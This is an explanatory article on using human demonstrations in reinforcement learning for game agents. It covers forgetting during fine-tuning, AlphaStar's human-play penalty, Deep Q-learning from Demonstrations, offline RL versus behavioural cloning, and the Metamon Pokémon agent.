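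RL also made the smaller model worse at some things. In the shooter Doom, its overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but its score for fighting while moving fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

### How early RL destroys cloned skills

A network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on one part of a game changes how it plays the others. If the agent keeps visiting those other parts, new data corrects the damage. Otherwise, it can lose the skills it needs there without affecting its current results.

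Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to fine-tune a network that had learned the dungeon game NetHack by imitation. The network had been trained to copy 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, the strongest rule-based program for the game. AutoAscend explores deep into the dungeon, but the network rarely left the first level, so nearly all the early RL data came from that level. With ordinary fine-tuning, the network lost skills it had copied for the deeper levels, and its score fell and did not recover.

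Forgetting also occurs when the initial policy knows only the later part of a game. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy on the rooms from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its starting level.

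A policy that loses part of a skill may no longer be able to perform it. In a simulated robot task, the policy's success rate at one stage fell to zero after 100,000 steps, although it still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. When a task needs many correct actions in a row, one bad mistake makes the policy fail, as happens with a policy cloned from demonstrations.

There are four common remedies:

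- *Kickstarting* adds a penalty for differing from the clone in the situations that the agent currently visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{clone}}(s)\,\|\,\pi(s)\bigr)\right]$$

- *Cloning replay* adds the same penalty in a stored set of situations from the original training.
- *Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to the weights themselves, $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i^{\text{clone}} - \theta_i)^2$, where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the clone's behaviour depends on weight $i$.
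- *Episodic memory* keeps the old examples among the data that the RL method trains on. This works only with methods that reuse old data, which excludes PPO.

In NetHack, kickstarting worked best, raising the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it failed completely because it pulled the agent towards the first policy even in the early rooms, where that policy had never learned to play. Cloning replay did best there because its stored situations came only from rooms that the first policy knew. Elastic weight consolidation usually did worse than cloning replay, but it needs less computation and no stored data.

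Both penalties have weaknesses. NetHack contains a box-pushing puzzle that earns no immediate points but unlocks useful equipment. The agent reached this puzzle only after getting deep into the dungeon, so kickstarting had no early data to protect the skill, while cloning replay rehearsed the skill throughout training. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that any of these methods can hold an agent back if the first policy is poor.

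### AlphaStar's penalty for drifting from human play

AlphaStar (2019) kept a penalty of this kind throughout RL. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to imitate StarCraft II players in the top 22%, giving it a summary of each player's strategy that included the first 20 units and buildings the player made. They left the summary blank in 10% of cases so that the network also learned to play without one. They then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" program from 87% to 96%.

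Reinforcement learning used the human data in three ways. Training started from the policy cloned from human play, and a penalty discouraged the agent from drifting away from that policy. The main agents also sometimes received a summary of the strategy from a human game, with extra rewards for following it.

Vinyals and colleagues wanted to keep alternative strategies available. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries air units, because using them well takes thousands of precise steps. RL then discourages air units before the agent has mastered them. The penalty and the extra rewards kept agents from abandoning such strategies.

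To measure the effect, they trained agents on one map with one of the game's three races, for 10 billion steps each:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone only, without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the clone | 1020 |
| Also the penalty for drifting | 1400 |
| Also the human strategy summaries | 1540 |

A program that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale, and the game's easiest built-in opponent has 418. The agent trained by RL without human data was rated below that opponent.

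Starting RL from the clone raised its rating by only 84 points. Adding the penalty raised it by another 380, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without the penalty. The small first gain is consistent with forgetting, though the experiment did not test for it directly. The low rating without human data may also reflect the limited training and the lack of a curriculum, so it does not prove that StarCraft requires human games.

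Other researchers have used similar penalties to keep agents compatible with human partners, as in human-regularised RL for Diplomacy.

### Demonstrations in the RL training data

PPO discards its data after every round, so demonstrations can only influence it through the starting weights or an extra term in the loss. Q-learning methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$. They can reuse old data, so they train repeatedly on a stored collection of past moves called a replay buffer.

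Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, put human play into that buffer. Their method has three steps:

1. Fill the buffer with demonstrations, including the rewards the players received, and train on these alone.
2. Let the agent play, and add its own moves to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new moves overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations.
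3. Train on a mixture of both, choosing moves with large prediction errors more often and giving demonstrations a small bonus.

Q-learning on demonstrations alone would go wrong, because players try only a few of the possible actions. If a player always jumped at a certain point in a game, the recordings contain no information about what running would have earned there. The network's estimate for running is then arbitrary and may be far too high. Q-learning calculates the value of earlier situations as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimate, so an overestimate for running would make those values too high as well.

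Hester and colleagues prevented this with a *margin loss*:

$$\max_a\bigl[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\bigr] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the player's action, and $l(a_E, a)$ is zero for that action and a positive margin for every other. If the player jumps, the margin is 0.8, and the network's estimates are 2.0 for jumping and 2.5 for running, the loss is 2.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training raises the estimate for jumping and lowers the one for running until jumping leads by 0.8, when the loss reaches zero. The network learns to imitate the player, and its estimates are a usable starting point for Q-learning. The margin loss applies only to demonstrations, so the agent can still learn from its own moves that another action is better.

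"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" reports results on 42 Atari games. Over the first million steps, its agent scored higher than a strong Q-learning agent without demonstrations in 41 of the games, and the agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent with demonstrations also scored higher than plain imitation in 39 games and beat the best human demonstration in 14.

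In a smaller experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (Ackermann, Spang and Gardi, 2025) alternated between cloning and Q-learning, reducing the share of cloning episodes from 80% to 20% during training. The agent won more than 70% of its games, while Q-learning alone often fell back into poor play. This is weak evidence about human data, because rule-based programs provided both the demonstrations and the opponents. The researchers had first tried human recordings but found the mix of actions in them too uneven.

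### Reinforcement learning on recorded games alone

*Offline RL* trains on recordings that include rewards, without playing any new games, so it can use results, which cloning ignores. Suppose two recorded games pass through the same middle position. One player opens well but blunders after that position, while the other opens badly but recovers from it and wins. An offline RL method can learn the good opening from the first game and the good ending from the second.

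The main risk is overestimating actions that the recordings rarely show, a problem Hester and colleagues also faced. Unlike an agent that can play, an offline agent cannot try such an action to learn its real value. Many offline methods therefore subtract a penalty from an action's estimated value, with a larger penalty for actions that appear less often in the data.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared what theory guarantees for each method. They assumed that a game's total reward is at most 1, as in a game that only rewards winning. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall compared with perfect play is at most

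$$\text{Cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{Offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

$H$ is roughly the length of the game, $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of recorded moves. $C^*$ is 1 if the recordings show perfect play and grows as they cover perfect play less well.

In a game with 100 moves, 1,000 states and 100 million recorded moves, the bounds come to:

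| Recordings | Cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play ($C^* = 1$) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Slightly imperfect ($C^* = 1.01$) | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The first term for cloning does not contain $N$, so more recordings of the same quality do not reduce it, and the clone keeps copying the mistakes in them. With perfect recordings, cloning has the better guarantee. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that guarantee by more than logarithmic factors unless the game has some helpful structure.

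They identify several conditions that favour offline RL:

- The recordings contain mistakes but cover the situations that a good player would meet. In long games, offline RL can then do better than a clone of the same amount of expert play.
- Only a few moments in the game are critical. On a wide road a driver can steer in many ways, but on a narrow bridge only a few of them are safe. Offline RL can learn from the rewards which actions are good enough on the road, while a clone tries to reproduce the exact steering everywhere.
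- The game starts from different positions than the recordings do.

In a simulation of a robot arm, policies cloned from expert recordings completed three tasks 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. Offline RL trained on the same amount of data from a program that made deliberate errors completed them 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time. The ranking was the same on seven Atari games.

On expert data, offline RL with standard settings often did no better than cloning, and it beat cloning on most tasks only after the researchers had tuned it. These tasks had a single learner, so the results do not show how well offline RL plays against opponents missing from the recordings.

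#### Metamon: learning Pokémon from old battles

*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied offline RL to human games on a large scale. Its system, Metamon, plays one-on-one battles under the rules of the first four generations of Pokémon games. Pokémon Showdown saves battles as a spectator sees them, which hides most of each player's team. The researchers' software filled in missing details from statistics on popular teams, then reconstructed what each player could see at each turn. After it discarded ambiguous cases, 475,000 battles remained, giving about 950,000 recordings, each from one player's side.

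One formula covers both cloning and offline RL. For each recorded action $a_t$, training minimises

$$-\,w \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \;-\; \lambda\,\bar Q$$

where $h_t$ is the network's summary of the battle so far and $\bar Q$ is the average estimated value of the actions that the policy might choose at that point. The choice of $w$ and $\lambda$ sets the method:

| Version | Weight $w$ on a recorded action | $\lambda$ |
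|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | Grows with the action's estimated advantage | 0 |
| Binary | 1 if the advantage is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Binary with values | 1 if the advantage is positive, otherwise 0 | Above 0 |

The binary version is cloning with a filter on individual moves. Unlike a filter on players' ratings, it can drop a strong player's mistakes and keep a weak player's good moves.

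Against stronger learned opponents, the offline RL versions clearly beat the cloned versions that used the same type of network. The RL versions performed about equally well, so the exact formula mattered little and most of the benefit came from the filtering.

Grigsby and colleagues then entered their agents anonymously on the public ladder. The largest agent trained by offline RL on human battles alone had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the generation. They then had their agents play each other and added these games to the training data, which grew to 5 million recordings. The estimated chance rose to between 64% and 80%, which placed the improved agent in the top 10% of active players.

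When the agents used realistic teams in self-play, the next agent became much stronger against agents like itself but did not improve consistently against people. It played human opponents as if they were copies of itself. The researchers then used deliberately unusual teams so that the network could distinguish artificial battles from human ones. Even the best agents sometimes made nonsensical moves in long battles, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies.

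### When human data helps and when it gets in the way

Human data helps most when an agent needs a long, exact sequence of actions before it receives any reward. In Minecraft and StarCraft II, RL without demonstrations made almost no progress in the amount of training the researchers ran. A curriculum can replace the demonstrations if a designer can shorten the game, as in Generals.io. Where RL alone works, human data mainly saves time, as it did in most of the Atari games.

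In games with partners or allies, human data also shows which conventions people follow, which self-play cannot discover.

The main argument against human data is that it could limit how strong an agent becomes. Starting from a cloned policy doesn't set a strict limit, since RL can move the policy anywhere. Straka and Schmid's 2025 agent learned to dodge enemy armies in ways the researchers had not seen even from top players. A fixed-weight penalty for departing from human play can limit the agent, because it keeps discouraging strong moves that people rarely make. Developers can reduce the weight during training, but the agent may then lose its cloned skills.

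Human habits can also persist through RL without affecting the win rate. AlphaStar could aim more precisely than a person at places outside its camera view, and it could select units anywhere on the map. It did not seem to exploit these abilities, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its initial training on human games. Not using them made the matches fairer, but starting from human play could also keep an agent from discovering useful techniques that no human uses.

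Most comparisons between training with and without human data stop after a fixed amount of training. This makes it hard to tell whether the data gives a lasting advantage or only a head start, or whether it eventually holds an agent back. In Generals.io, for example, the early lead from reward shaping shrank with further training. A fair test of starting from a cloned policy would train agents with and without it until neither improved.
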